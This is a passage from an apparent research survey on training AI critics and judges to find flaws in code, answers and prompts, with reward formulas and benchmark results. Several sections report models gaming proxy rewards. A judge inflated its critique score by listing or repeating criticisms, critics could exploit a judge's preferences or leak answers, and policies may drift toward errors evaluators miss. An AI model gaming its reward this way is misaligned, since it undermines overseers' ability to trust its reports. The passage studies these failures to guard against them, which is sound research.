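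An experiment with an independent answer key was less encouraging. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult competition problem, one that passed the tests and one that failed, and had twenty minutes to identify the correct one without running any code. Critiques from an early version of the critic, without the search procedure, did not help significantly. The researchers suspect this was because they had sampled many programs to find solutions to these problems, while the critic had a single attempt at each. They did not test whether a policy improves when a critic helps its human raters. They assumed that catching more bugs leads to better training data, and noted that a critic could introduce consistent biases of its own.

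The study also suggests that models do not always detect more flaws than they state. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to judge only whether someone had tampered with a program. In the tenth of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still found the inserted bug about 54% of the time. Having to describe a specific flaw may make a model examine details it could skip when answering yes or no, so detection does not set an upper limit on what a critique can contain.

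### Inserted and natural flaws

A person who inserts a bug usually changes one place in a finished program and must be able to explain the change. A model's own bug may come from misreading the request, in which case every line can be consistent with the wrong goal and changing a single line won't fix the program. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that real bugs can span many lines and be hard to explain simply, and that they did not study such cases. Their inserted bugs were also more severe than the natural ones and harder for people to find, partly because contractors favored bugs that the existing critic missed.

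These differences affected what CriticGPT learned. Without the search procedure, it left out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs, and it sometimes covered fewer serious natural flaws than ChatGPT, which had received more training. CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs than a version of ChatGPT with similar training, so its skill with inserted bugs largely carried over.

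A test on inserted bugs can overstate a critic's recall if it overrepresents the kinds of bugs the critic finds most easily. Suppose a critic finds 80% of coding slips and 50% of misread requests. If slips make up 90% of the inserted bugs and misread requests the rest, the critic's recall on the test is 77%. If slips make up only 40% of natural bugs, the same critic's recall on those is 62%.

The share of faulty programs affects precision in the same way. Suppose a critic reports the real bug in 80% of faulty programs and an invented one in 20% of correct programs. About 97% of its reports are real in a test set where 90% of programs are faulty, but only half are real in everyday use, where perhaps 20% of programs are faulty. A critic that trains mostly on faulty programs may also learn to report bugs in code that works. Saunders and colleagues required their model to write a critique even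 of a perfect answer, but noted that its yes-or-no answer could be used to decide whether to request one.

Natural bugs that people have already caught are also a biased sample, because they are the ones people can catch. Flaws that nobody has noticed are missing from both test sets. These flaws matter most for reward hacking, since a policy trained against an evaluator is likely to drift toward errors the evaluator misses. McAleese and colleagues suggest training models to insert the bugs, which should make the bugs more like other models' errors. But this would not show how a policy's errors change once the policy starts adapting to the critic.

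### Right verdicts with wrong reasons

Later work has shown that stronger models still give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) studies judges that write a critique of two answers before choosing the better one. In one example, both answers explain the causes of the French Revolution, and one contains historical errors. The judge correctly chose the other answer, but wrote that both were factually correct and praised the winner's structure.

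To measure how often a correct verdict comes with a flawed critique, the researchers compared the models' critiques with human ones in HelpSteer3, a collection of paired answers with written comments. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from RM-R1, a small open model trained as a judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro also decided which critiques matched the human ones, so its own figure may be too low. This mismatch was very rare on mathematics problems, because a model seldom reaches the right number by bad reasoning. But a judge choosing between two answers is right half the time by guessing, so training that rewards only the verdict also reinforces whatever critique came with a lucky guess.

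The human critiques can be used to check a model's reasons as well as its verdict. To find the best way to do this, Wang and colleagues labeled 49 model-written critiques by hand as correct or incorrect and tested several automatic checks against their labels. When they asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether a critique was correct, its answers matched 73% of the labels. When it instead extracted the main points from the human and model-written critiques and measured their overlap by F1, agreement rose to 92%. For the cheaper GPT-5 mini, the figures were 49% and 86%. With only 49 critiques, each one changes a result by two percentage points, but the gains from comparing with a human critique are much larger than that.

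They then built this comparison into the reward for training a judge:

- −1 if the output does not follow the required format
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right but the critique does not match the human one
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and the F1 score for the match is above 0.5

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose it is 0.5, and the judge produces four critiques that all have the right verdict, but only one matches the human critique. A reward for verdicts alone would be 1 for all four, so the judge would learn nothing from them under GRPO. With the extra term, the rewards are 1.5, 1, 1 and 1, so the matching critique has an advantage of 0.375 and the others have −0.125, before any division by the standard deviation.

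Few datasets include human critiques, so the researchers trained another reward model to predict the reward for the rest of their 164,000 answer pairs. They kept updating it on the human critiques as the judge changed, because a frozen version became steadily less accurate. In a test where half the data had human critiques, this method worked about as well as having critiques for all the data. Adding the extra reward only where human critiques existed, and using verdicts alone elsewhere, was worse than never using critiques.

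Over seven test sets, the small version of the judge chose the better answer 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 61.6% for an otherwise identical judge trained on verdicts alone. (The paper reports an overall score of 64.8%, which does not match its seven individual scores.) The new judge beat two other published judges of the same size by 4.5 and 5.9 points, but much of that lead must come from other differences in training. The judge trained on human critiques also wrote "incorrect" and "unusable" more often, and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often. Harsher wording does not prove that a critique is accurate, but the new judge also paired a right verdict with a flawed critique less often than other models of similar size.

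Wang and colleagues then used each small judge as the reward for training a policy, and four other language models compared the two policies' answers. The policy trained with the new judge won 52% of the comparisons, the one trained with the verdict-only judge won 39%, and the rest were ties. The winning policy also wrote shorter answers, which is some evidence that better critiques make a judge less likely to reward length. However, training lasted only 100 steps, and the language models that picked the winners may also favor longer answers.

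The judge also learned to exploit the measure of critique accuracy. When the researchers rewarded recall, it wrote a very large number of criticisms, like the critic that lists every kind of flaw for every program. Its training reward rose while its results on the test sets fell. Rewarding F1 instead delayed the problem, but in longer runs the judge began to repeat the same criticism many times, and its reward for critiques rose while its verdicts got worse. The researchers then instructed the model that compared the critiques to check for repetition first.

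Human critiques also miss real flaws. CriticGPT found many bugs that experienced reviewers had missed. If a critic reports a real flaw that the human reviewer overlooked, comparing it with the human critique counts the flaw as a false claim. Training on such comparisons could teach a critic to report only what people tend to notice.

### Testing a critique by its correction

Researchers can also test a critique without comparing texts, by having an editor use it to revise the output and measuring whether the revision is better. A critique that names a real flaw but gives the wrong cause can pass a test of content and fail this one, as with program 5 in the table. Some researchers also use this measure as a reward for training critics.

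Wang and colleagues had their two small judges critique the same answers, then gave the critiques to Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions to change only what the critiques called for.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval+) |
|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 62.9% | 77.1% |
| Best of eight answers, chosen by the new judge | 67.6% | 86.0% |
| Revision with critiques from the verdict-only judge | 67.0% | 82.3% |
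| Revision with critiques from the new judge | 68.4% | 87.2% |

The new judge's critiques led to better revisions, especially for code. But choosing the best of eight answers, without revising any of them, worked nearly as well. The editor was also far stronger than the judges and could have solved many of the problems itself, so the scores partly depend on how strictly it followed its instructions.

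A model can improve an answer without a critique, so a fair test also needs revisions made without one. Saunders and colleagues included these and found that critiques helped only when the model wrote several and picked the one it rated most helpful. Revisions made without critiques seemed to do at least as well when the model could also choose among several of them. Small models did not benefit from either kind of revision. An accurate critique can therefore look useless if the model revising the answer is weak, and a strong model can compensate for a bad critique.

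### Judgment without an answer key

There may be no test to run on a research proposal and no agreed list of its flaws. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, using experienced researchers' preferences in place of an answer key. The benchmark scores verdicts rather than critiques, but it shows how hard it is to establish even which of two outputs is better.

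A language model wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each group of proposals, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments made after discussion and with strong confidence.

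To build the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other experts would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time, a measure of agreement rather than correctness. If experienced researchers share a mistaken preference, a model that judges better than they do will lose points.

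The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answer 60% of the time, and the other models ranged from 41% to scores indistinguishable from chance. With only 92 pairs, a model that guessed would usually score between about 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, which suggests the 60% was not just luck.

Some errors resembled those caused by surface features. Reversing the order of two proposals changed some models' stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on pairs of proposals written for the same question rose by 17 points, though there were only 18 such pairs. In tests that included examples of earlier human ratings, models often used them to work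 out which techniques a particular researcher liked instead of learning what made a proposal good.

One reader of the *TASTE* post objected that neither the people nor the models had enough time to form a considered opinion. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Longer reviews might raise agreement among the experts and change which proposals they preferred.

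Models do much better at research when experiments can show whether they are right. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed a series of experiments on eight machine learning problems, and a separate coding model ran them and reported the results. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing for its experiments as the best human expert to reach the same score. Designing experiments is a different skill from judging a proposal, so the lack of an answer key may not fully explain the contrast with *TASTE*. A model in *TasteVal* can also correct a bad idea after seeing the results, whereas a judge in *TASTE* gives its verdict before anyone has run an experiment.

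The disagreement among experts is also a problem for training critics. CriticGPT became much worse when its raters had no known bug, and the researchers in *TASTE* had even less to guide them. Discussion and confidence ratings produced more consistent preferences, but the two filters together discarded most of the judgments. A critic trained on the remaining judgments would learn mainly from the cases experts found clearest, and its accuracy on harder cases would remain unknown.

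## Training a critic by the revisions it produces

Inserted bugs and human critiques are expensive to collect, so several research groups train critics without labeled critiques or examples of good ones. They give each critique to a model that revises the original output, then reward the critic if the revision is good. This requires a way to check the revisions.

### The training loop

For `count_to`, one round of training works like this:

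1. The policy writes the faulty program with `range(1, n)`.
2. The critic writes several critiques of it.
3. A reviser, usually the policy itself, writes a separate revision in response to each critique.
4. A unit test or a judge scores the revisions.
5. The optimizer makes the critiques that led to good revisions more probable.

With GRPO, the optimizer compares the rewards of critiques written for the same program and updates the critic's weights instead of the policy's. Most of these methods keep the reviser fixed, so differences in reward come from the critiques and from chance.

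Luck can greatly affect a critique's reward. Suppose the reviser succeeds 60% of the time after an accurate critique and 30% of the time after a spurious one. With one revision for each, the accurate critique gets the higher reward only 42% of the time, and most other cases are ties. With five revisions for each, its average reward is higher 75% of the time.

### Unit tests as the reward

Xie and colleagues call their method CTRL (Critic Training via Reinforcement Learning). The critic and the reviser both start as Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model with 32 billion parameters, but they train only the critic. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests for the problem, and 0 otherwise.

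An untrained critic rarely leads the reviser to a correct program, so reinforcement learning would have few successes to learn from. The researchers therefore begin by running each program and giving the critic a hint based on the result, such as a failed input with the expected and actual outputs. The critic writes a critique using the hint, then learns to write the same critique without it. In the second stage, the researchers train the critic with GRPO on 18,820 programming problems, comparing eight critiques of each program. They had first tried PPO, but its predictions of each critique's quality were unstable.

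The table shows results on CodeContests after one revision. "Fixed" and "broken" are percentages of all the problems.

| Critic | Fixed | Broken | Solved after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | – | – | 7.88% |
| Untrained | 2.30% | 1.82% | 8.36% |
| After the first stage | 3.52% | 3.03% | 8.36% |
| After both stages | 4.73% | 0.85% | 11.76% |
| GPT-4o, untrained | 4.85% | 2.06% | 10.67% |

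Nearly two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning came from the reviser breaking fewer correct programs, and the rest from it fixing more faulty ones. With the trained critic, which saw no test output, the reviser solved 11.76% of problems, the same share as with an untrained critic that did see test output. After five rounds of critique and revision, the reviser solved 16.24% of problems with the trained critic and 12.48% with GPT-4o as critic.

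Gains on other benchmarks were smaller. One revision raised the success rate from 30.5% to 33.2% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and from 77.8% to 78.8% on the easier MBPP+. The share of LiveCodeBench programs that timed out also rose, from 10.5% to 16.6%.

### A judge's preferences as the reward

For tasks without tests, a judge can compare each revision with the original. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, use this comparison in a method they call refinement-oriented critique optimization. They define the utility of a critique c as

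U(c) = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_M) / M

Here M is the number of revisions written from the critique. The score s_j is 1 if the judge prefers revision j to the original, 0.5 if it finds them equally good and 0 if it prefers the original. The researchers sample four critiques of each output and five revisions for each critique. The judge compares each revision with the original twice, once in each order, so each critique's utility is an average of ten judgments.

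The table shows an invented example for `count_to`, with one judgment per revision.

| Critique | Better | Equal | Worse | Utility | Target change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "n is missing. Use `n + 1`." | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | × 3.5 |
| "Check where the range ends." | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 | × 0.47 |
| "Add comments." | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0.6 | × 0.06 |
| "The list starts at 0." | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0.1 | × 0.0004 |

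The last column shows the factor by which the method tries to change each critique's probability. This target factor is exp(U/β) divided by its average over the four critiques, and training reduces the squared difference between the logarithms of the actual and target factors. The researchers set β to 0.1, which strongly favors the best critique. The second critique helped, but its probability would fall by about half. GRPO would have raised that probability, because the critique's utility is above the group's average of 0.625.

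The request for comments doesn't fix anything, but it scores above 0.5 because the judge happened to prefer one of the commented versions. Utility is therefore a proxy reward, and a critic could increase its reward by recommending whatever the judge overrates.

Yu and colleagues trained five critics, each with 7 to 13 billion parameters, on dialogue, summarization, question answering, mathematics and code. Four Llama models wrote the original outputs and the revisions, and a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters was the judge. For comparison, the researchers also trained critics on the judge's preferences between critiques. The table gives results for the critic based on Llama 3 8B, averaged over five revisers. GPT-4 judged utility in these tests, while GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has an answer key and MBPP has unit tests.

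| Feedback | Utility | GSM8K | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, original answer | – | 42.1% | 35.8% |
| None, revised answer | 72.6 | 54.4% | 37.2% |
| Untrained critic | 75.8 | 58.1% | 39.3% |
| Critic trained on preferred critiques | 72.9 | 60.8% | 39.0% |
| Critic trained on utility | 84.3 | 71.0% | 41.1% |
| Untrained critic, Llama 3 70B | 82.2 | 76.1% | 41.6% |

Training the critic on utility worked much better than training it on preferred critiques. The gain also appears on GSM8K and MBPP, so it does not depend only on GPT-4's preferences. However, the trained critic beat the much larger untrained one on utility but not on either benchmark, which suggests that GPT-4's preferences somewhat overstate how useful the trained critic's critiques were.

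People also find revisions easier to compare than critiques. When three doctoral students compared pairs of outputs, any two of them agreed on the better revision 74% to 80% of the time, but on the better critique only 59% to 63% of the time. For question answering, they preferred the trained critic's critiques to the untrained critic's by 42.5% to 22.5%, but slightly preferred the revisions based on the untrained critic's critiques. That comparison covered only 40 answers, but it shows that the critiques people prefer don't always lead to better revisions.

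Utility varied little across five different judges, including the critic itself, ranging from 82.6 to 84.7. It was lower, at 77.5, with a sixth judge that picked the better answer only 54% of the time on a standard benchmark.

### Why the critic also needs a reward for its verdict

A critic's verdict matters because it tells the reviser whether to change anything. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that rewarding only the revision does not reliably teach a critic to tell right answers from wrong ones. They trained critics on GSM8K with three versions of the reward:

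- 1 if the revised answer is correct, and 0 otherwise
- the revised answer's score minus the original's
- 1 for correcting a wrong answer, 0.2 for keeping a right one and 0 if the revised answer is wrong

With the first two rewards, critics became too cautious. They broke fewer right answers but did not correct many more wrong ones. These two rewards are nearly equivalent because the original answer's score is the same for every critique of that answer, so it cancels when the optimizer compares the critiques. With the third reward, critics pushed for more changes, which corrected more wrong answers but risked breaking right ones. In all three cases, verdicts improved for either right or wrong answers and got worse for the other kind.

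The reward depends only loosely on whether the critic's verdict is correct. The policy in these experiments, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, already answered about 66% of GSM8K problems correctly, so a critic that approved every answer could average a reward of about 0.66 without checking any of them. A critic that correctly flags a wrong answer gets no reward unless the reviser then finds the right one, while one that objects to a right answer still gets the full reward if the reviser ignores the objection.

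Critique-RL therefore trains the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one, and there are no revisions. In the second, the reward is

r = r_revision + w × r_verdict

Both terms on the right are 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. The weight w is given as 0.2 in one place in the paper and 0.9 in another. If w is 0.2, a critic that correctly rejects a wrong answer receives a reward of at least 0.2 even when the revision fails. A penalty also keeps the critic close to its first-stage version.

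The table shows results for models with 7 billion parameters. MATH is a set of competition problems.

| Critic | MATH, revised answers | MATH, verdicts | GSM8K, revised answers | GSM8K, verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | – |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 79.4% |
| Revision reward only, as in CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 83.4% |
| Two-stage training | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 90.4% |

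With the smaller 3-billion-parameter models, two-stage training reached 48.6% on MATH. Skipping the first stage lowered this to 47.6%, and removing the verdict reward and the penalty from the second stage lowered it to 47.3%, so each part adds about a point. Xie and colleagues' measurements fit this account. Their first stage, in which the hints revealed whether each program was correct, raised the critic's F1 score for verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6. Rewarding revisions then raised it only to 69.1.

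A critic can also give accurate verdicts without doing much to improve revisions. In *RefCritic*, Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a critic with 14 billion parameters, raising the share of correct verdicts from 51.8% to 80.6%. Yet the share of problems solved after revision on AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, rose only from 14.5% to 15.0%. The critic often gave vague suggestions or reached the right verdict by poor reasoning. Reinforcement learning on verdicts alone then raised the share of problems solved to 19.6%. With a reward for successful revisions added in the last part of training, it reached 21.2%. Most of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore came from rewarding verdicts.

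Other systems combine the two rewards differently. *ProCrit* (2026), which detects sarcasm in posts with images, rewards a critic for accurate scores and for feedback that visibly improves a frozen model's answer. *ReCrit* (2026) penalizes turning a right answer into a wrong one more heavily than leaving a wrong answer uncorrected.

### Training the critic and the policy together

If the policy also learns, the best critique may be one that it can't yet use well but will learn to use. Singh, Sredharan and colleagues (2026), in *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback*, treat this as a bilevel problem, meaning one optimization problem nested inside another:

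maximize U(φ, θ*(φ)) over φ, where θ*(φ) is the θ that maximizes U(φ, θ)

Here φ is the critic's weights, θ is the policy's weights, and U is the expected reward of the revised answer. The method, called Bi-NAC, optimizes the critic for how well the policy would do after adapting fully to the critiques. Retraining the policy completely after every change to the critic would be far too slow, so Bi-NAC updates both models throughout training, with a penalty for the gap between the current policy and the best one for that critic.

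Both levels maximize the same reward, so the bilevel problem has the same best solution as training the two models jointly. Any advantage of the bilevel version must therefore come from how training proceeds. The table shows results for 1-billion-parameter Llama models on MATH-500, a subset of MATH.

| Critic | Policy | Correct after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% |
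| None, fixed generic instruction | Trained | 39.6% |
| Trained | Trained, without the bilevel penalty | 41.8% |
| Trained | Trained, with the bilevel penalty | 46.6% |

Ordinary GRPO, with no critique or revision, reached 36.6%. The paper's main claim is the improvement from 39.6% with fixed feedback to 46.6% with a trained critic. It describes the fixed feedback as critiques from a frozen language model, but its detailed results list 39.6% for a method that always tells the policy to think carefully and produce a correct answer. The seven-point gap may therefore reflect both having specific critiques and training the critic. The clearest comparison between a frozen and a trained critic uses an untrained policy, where training the critic added 2.6 points.

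Bi-NAC also learned faster on MBPP, reaching high accuracy within 400 steps. GRPO barely improved during the first 600 steps, and 74% of its groups gave no learning signal. According to the paper, a frozen critic raised training accuracy by about 0.1 and a trained one by about 0.4.

### Controls for other explanations

A revision can succeed because the reviser improved the output on its own, or because the critique gave away the answer. A critic that works well with one reviser may also fail with another. The table shows which of the four main methods have experiments that address these possibilities.

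| Method | Revision without a specific critique | Safeguard against leaked answers | Reviser not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL (Xie and colleagues) | No | Prompt forbids direct solutions | GPT-4o |
| Refinement-oriented critique optimization (Yu and colleagues) | Yes | None reported | Llama 3 70B |
| Critique-RL (Xi and colleagues) | Only with a separately trained policy | None reported | Two stronger models |
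| Bi-NAC (Singh and colleagues) | Yes, with a generic instruction | None reported | No |

### Improvement without a useful critique

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) tests a related method with the most thorough controls. The method rewards a critic only if a judge finds that the critique identified a real weakness, that the reviser followed it, and that the text improved in that respect. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues gave the same reviser, Qwen3-8B, different kinds of feedback on the same drafts, which averaged 72.33 points on WritingBench, a benchmark of writing tasks.

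| Feedback | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| None | 0.97 |
| Generic critique | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's critique of a different draft | 0.55 |
| Untrained critic with 120 billion parameters | 1.49 |
| Critic trained only on the quality of revisions | 2.11 |
| Trained critic's critique of the same draft | 2.78 |

The trained critic's advice clearly helped because it fit the draft. However, nearly half of the 2.11-point gain from the critic trained only on revision quality would have occurred without any critique. Comparing revisions only with the first draft can therefore make a critic look about twice as useful as it is. This affects training less, because the reviser's own ability raises the rewards of all the critiques in a group and mostly cancels out in GRPO.

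One of Xi and colleagues' results shows why this control matters. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, a reasoning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 30.4% after feedback from a critic trained with Critique-RL. Feedback from a critic that had only been fine-tuned raised it almost as much, to 29.8%, even though just 24% of that critic's verdicts were correct. The critic would have scored nearly as well by approving every answer. The model probably gained mostly from having a second attempt, but the researchers did not test a second attempt without a critique.

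Critique-RL compares its method with other ways to train a policy on MATH. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained to correct itself without a critic reached 56.5%, close to the 58.4% reached with the trained critic. A policy trained to answer directly reached 49.8%, or 56.8% with a majority vote over twelve answers. The critic therefore seems to improve accuracy beyond what extra attempts achieve, but by much less than the 12.7 points gained over the original answers.

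The researchers also examined 600 critiques that had led to a correct revision of a wrong answer. GPT-4o, with access to reference solutions, found that 96.2% had the right verdict and rated 93.3% as high quality. These figures are weak evidence of the critic's usual accuracy, because the sample left out every critique that failed to get a wrong answer corrected and every critique of a right answer.

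### Leaked answers

The easiest way for a critic to produce a correct revision may be to solve the problem itself and state the answer. In a mathematics task, the critique "The answer should be 42" would earn the full reward without identifying any error. This does no harm to a user who only wants the right answer, but such a critic can help only with problems it can solve, and its critiques don't show a person where the policy went wrong.

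It isn't always clear whether a critique offers a fix or leaks the answer. "Use `n + 1`" gives away the whole solution to `count_to`, but it is also what a good reviewer would write.

Xie and colleagues' prompt tells the critic not to provide direct solutions, but their reward does not penalize them. One of their sample critiques concerns a program that counts the substrings of a binary string with at most k zeros or at most k ones. The program counts the two groups separately and adds them, so it counts substrings in both groups twice. The critique mentions this overlap but also wrongly claims that the program misses some substrings. Its advice to check all substrings with nested loops amounts to a complete solution in words. A program that followed this advice would count correctly but run more slowly. Such advice could explain some of the extra timeouts on LiveCodeBench.

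Tang and colleagues remove critiques that might leak solutions from their fine-tuning data, but their reinforcement learning stage has no such filter. A direct penalty is possible. *One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (2026) describes a model that rewrites questions to make them easier for another model to reason about. It loses reward if its rewriting makes the correct answer too easy to predict:

penalty if PPL(answer | original question) / PPL(answer | rewritten question) > τ

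PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the answer is under a judge model, and τ is a threshold. If perplexity falls from 40 to 2, the ratio is 20, which exceeds a τ of 10, so the model is penalized. Applying this penalty to critics would be difficult, because an accurate critique should also make the right answer more predictable. The threshold would have to be high enough to allow useful corrections but low enough to catch critiques that give away the answer.

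Another test would be to have the trained critic solve the problems alone. None of the four main papers reports this, but Xi and colleagues' directly trained policy, which was 49.8% accurate, allows a comparison. If their critic only passed on its own answers, the revised answers should be about as accurate as that policy's. The revised answers were 58.4% accurate, so leaking probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The comparison is rough because the critic also benefits from seeing the first attempt.

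### Critics with unfamiliar revisers

CTRL's critic transferred unevenly to GPT-4o. On CodeContests, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 20.6% to 23.0% after one revision with the trained critic and to 25.5% after five. On LiveCodeBench, one revision raised it from 32.3% to 33.4% with the trained critic, but to 35.4% with the untrained one. On MBPP+, the trained critic made almost no difference.

Yu and colleagues tested their critics with Llama 3 70B, which had not written any of the training revisions. The utility of its revisions was 87.5 without a critique but fell to 79.4 with critiques from the untrained Llama 3 8B critic. Training that critic raised the utility to 89.1, only slightly better than with no critique. With the other four trained critics, it was between 90.3 and 93.6.

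Xi and colleagues' critic raised a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 79.1% to 80.3%. A critic that was only fine-tuned had almost no effect. Bi-NAC worked with critics and policies from different model families, but each pair was trained together, so those results don't show how a trained critic would work with a policy it hadn't trained with.

Kim and colleagues measured how much less a model gains from a critic that was trained with a different reviser. They trained three critics from the same starting model, each with a different reviser, and used their critiques to train Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B gained 3.63 points with the critic for which it had been the reviser, compared with 2.75 and 2.29 with the critics trained with two smaller revisers, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. In separate tests, a judge rated critiques from larger, untrained critics more highly, but these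 critiques did not reliably lead to better revisions by the same reviser.

A critic can also become less useful as the policy it trains improves. Kim and colleagues therefore alternated between training the critic and training the policy for three rounds. The resulting policy scored 76.72, compared with 75.96 when each was trained once on the same total number of examples. Human readers showed a clearer difference than the scores did, preferring the three-round texts on 36 of 50 prompts and the single-round texts on 5.

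## Improving prompts and other texts with critiques

Critique and revision can also improve a text without changing any model's weights. The text might be a prompt, a program, a drawing written as code or a molecule written as a string of characters. A finished program or molecule is useful in itself, but a prompt has to work on many questions that the editor (the model that revises it) has never seen. Changing the prompt changes the policy, because the same model then answers differently.

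### Critiques passed back through a chain of calls

Applications often call a language model several times in a row, so an error in the final output may come from an early step. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, describe a system that passes critiques back through such a chain. Suppose a prompt asks a model for Python functions, the model writes the faulty `count_to`, and a judge evaluates it. TextGrad then takes three steps:

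1. A model reads the program and its evaluation and writes a critique of the program, such as "The list omits n."
2. A model reads the prompt, the program and that critique, and writes a critique of the prompt, such as "Ask for a check that ranges include their last number."
3. The editor rewrites the prompt to follow the second critique.

TextGrad is named after the gradients that pass back through a neural network during training, but its messages are ordinary critiques. If several later calls use the same text, the editor receives critiques from all of them.

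In one experiment, GPT-4o wrote the critiques and edited the prompt for the weaker GPT-3.5. After 12 rounds with three examples each, GPT-3.5's accuracy had risen from 77.8% to 91.9% at counting objects and from 72.9% to 81.1% on GSM8K. DSPy, a system that added worked examples to the prompt instead of critiquing it, reached 84.9% at counting objects and 81.1% on GSM8K.

GPT-4o also revised its own solutions to LeetCode Hard, a set of difficult programming problems. It solved 23% on its first attempt, 31% with an earlier self-critique method called Reflexion, and 36% with TextGrad. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, TextGrad raised accuracy from 51% to 55%. However, TextGrad's score came from a majority vote over its successive answers, while the baseline answered only once, so voting may explain some of that gain.

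### A pool of prompts with different strengths

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine critiques with a search over many prompts. GEPA begins with one prompt and repeats these steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the pool and runs it on three training examples.
2. A feedback function returns a score for each output and a text about it, such as a compiler error or a list of missed requirements.
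3. The editor reads the prompt, the outputs and the feedback, and writes a new prompt.
4. If the new prompt scores better on the same three examples, GEPA tests it on a validation set and adds it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the highest average validation score, but during the search it sometimes edits prompts with lower averages. Suppose the validation set has four questions, and prompt A solves the first three, B solves only the fourth, and C solves only the first two. GEPA excludes C because A does at least as well on every question. It then picks A three times in four and B one time in four, in proportion to the number of questions on which each is best. B stays in the search despite having the lowest average because A lacks whatever lets B solve the fourth question.

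The resulting prompts can be long and specific. In a system that searches Wikipedia in several steps, the original prompt was only an instruction to write a search query based on the question and a summary of the first results. GEPA's version includes guidance that the query should target what is still missing. For example, if the summary gives the population of a small parish but the question concerns the wider region, the model should search for the region.

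### Feedback Descent

Lee and colleagues use a simpler loop that keeps a single best version and remembers earlier critiques, including those of rejected versions:

```
best = first version, written from the task description
history = []
repeat T times:
    candidate = editor(best, history)
    preferred, critique = evaluator(candidate, best)
    add (candidate, critique) to history
    if preferred:
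        best = candidate
return best
```

The table traces two rounds for `count_to`, with invented critiques.

| Step | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Best version so far | `range(1, n)` | `range(1, n)` |
| Critiques in the history | None | "Starting at 0 is wrong, and both versions omit n." |
| Candidate | `range(0, n)` | `range(1, n + 1)` |
| Evaluator prefers | Best version so far | Candidate |
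| New critique | "Starting at 0 is wrong, and both versions omit n." | "The list now includes n." |

The first edit is a guess because the history is empty. It makes the program worse, but the critique of that edit leads to the correct program in the next round. A preference alone would have shown only that starting at 0 was a mistake.

The experiments depart somewhat from this outline. For molecule design, the editor received feedback on only the ten best molecules so far. For prompt optimization, a language model guessed which kinds of question one prompt handled better than another, and the system passed on only the guesses that a statistical test supported.

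### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

The table shows accuracy in percent for Qwen3 8B, a small open model. HotpotQA has questions that require several documents, IFBench tests following precise instructions, HoVer tests finding the documents needed to check a claim, and PUPA rewards good answers that don't leak private information. MIPROv2 is a prompt optimizer that uses scores to search over instructions and worked examples.

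| Method | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | 48.8 |
| GRPO | 43.3 | 35.9 | 38.7 | 86.7 | 51.1 |
| MIPROv2 | 55.3 | 36.2 | 47.3 | 81.6 | 55.1 |
| GEPA | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 61.3 |
| Feedback Descent | 60.0 | 38.8 | 60.0 | 90.9 | 62.4 |

Lee and colleagues ran only Feedback Descent and copied the other four rows from Agrawal and colleagues, so both papers' gains over GRPO are relative to the same training runs. With GPT-4.1 Mini, GEPA averaged 67.0% on these tasks and Feedback Descent 66.6%, so neither is clearly better.

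A rollout is one run of the system on an example, including the evaluation. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task, and GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The headline claim that GEPA needs up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where it found its final prompt after 678 rollouts, though its whole search took 3,593. GEPA matched GRPO's best validation score within 1,179 rollouts on every task. Lee and colleagues describe the budgets in their comparison as matched, which is hard to reconcile with the GRPO scores they copied, since those took 24,000 rollouts per task.

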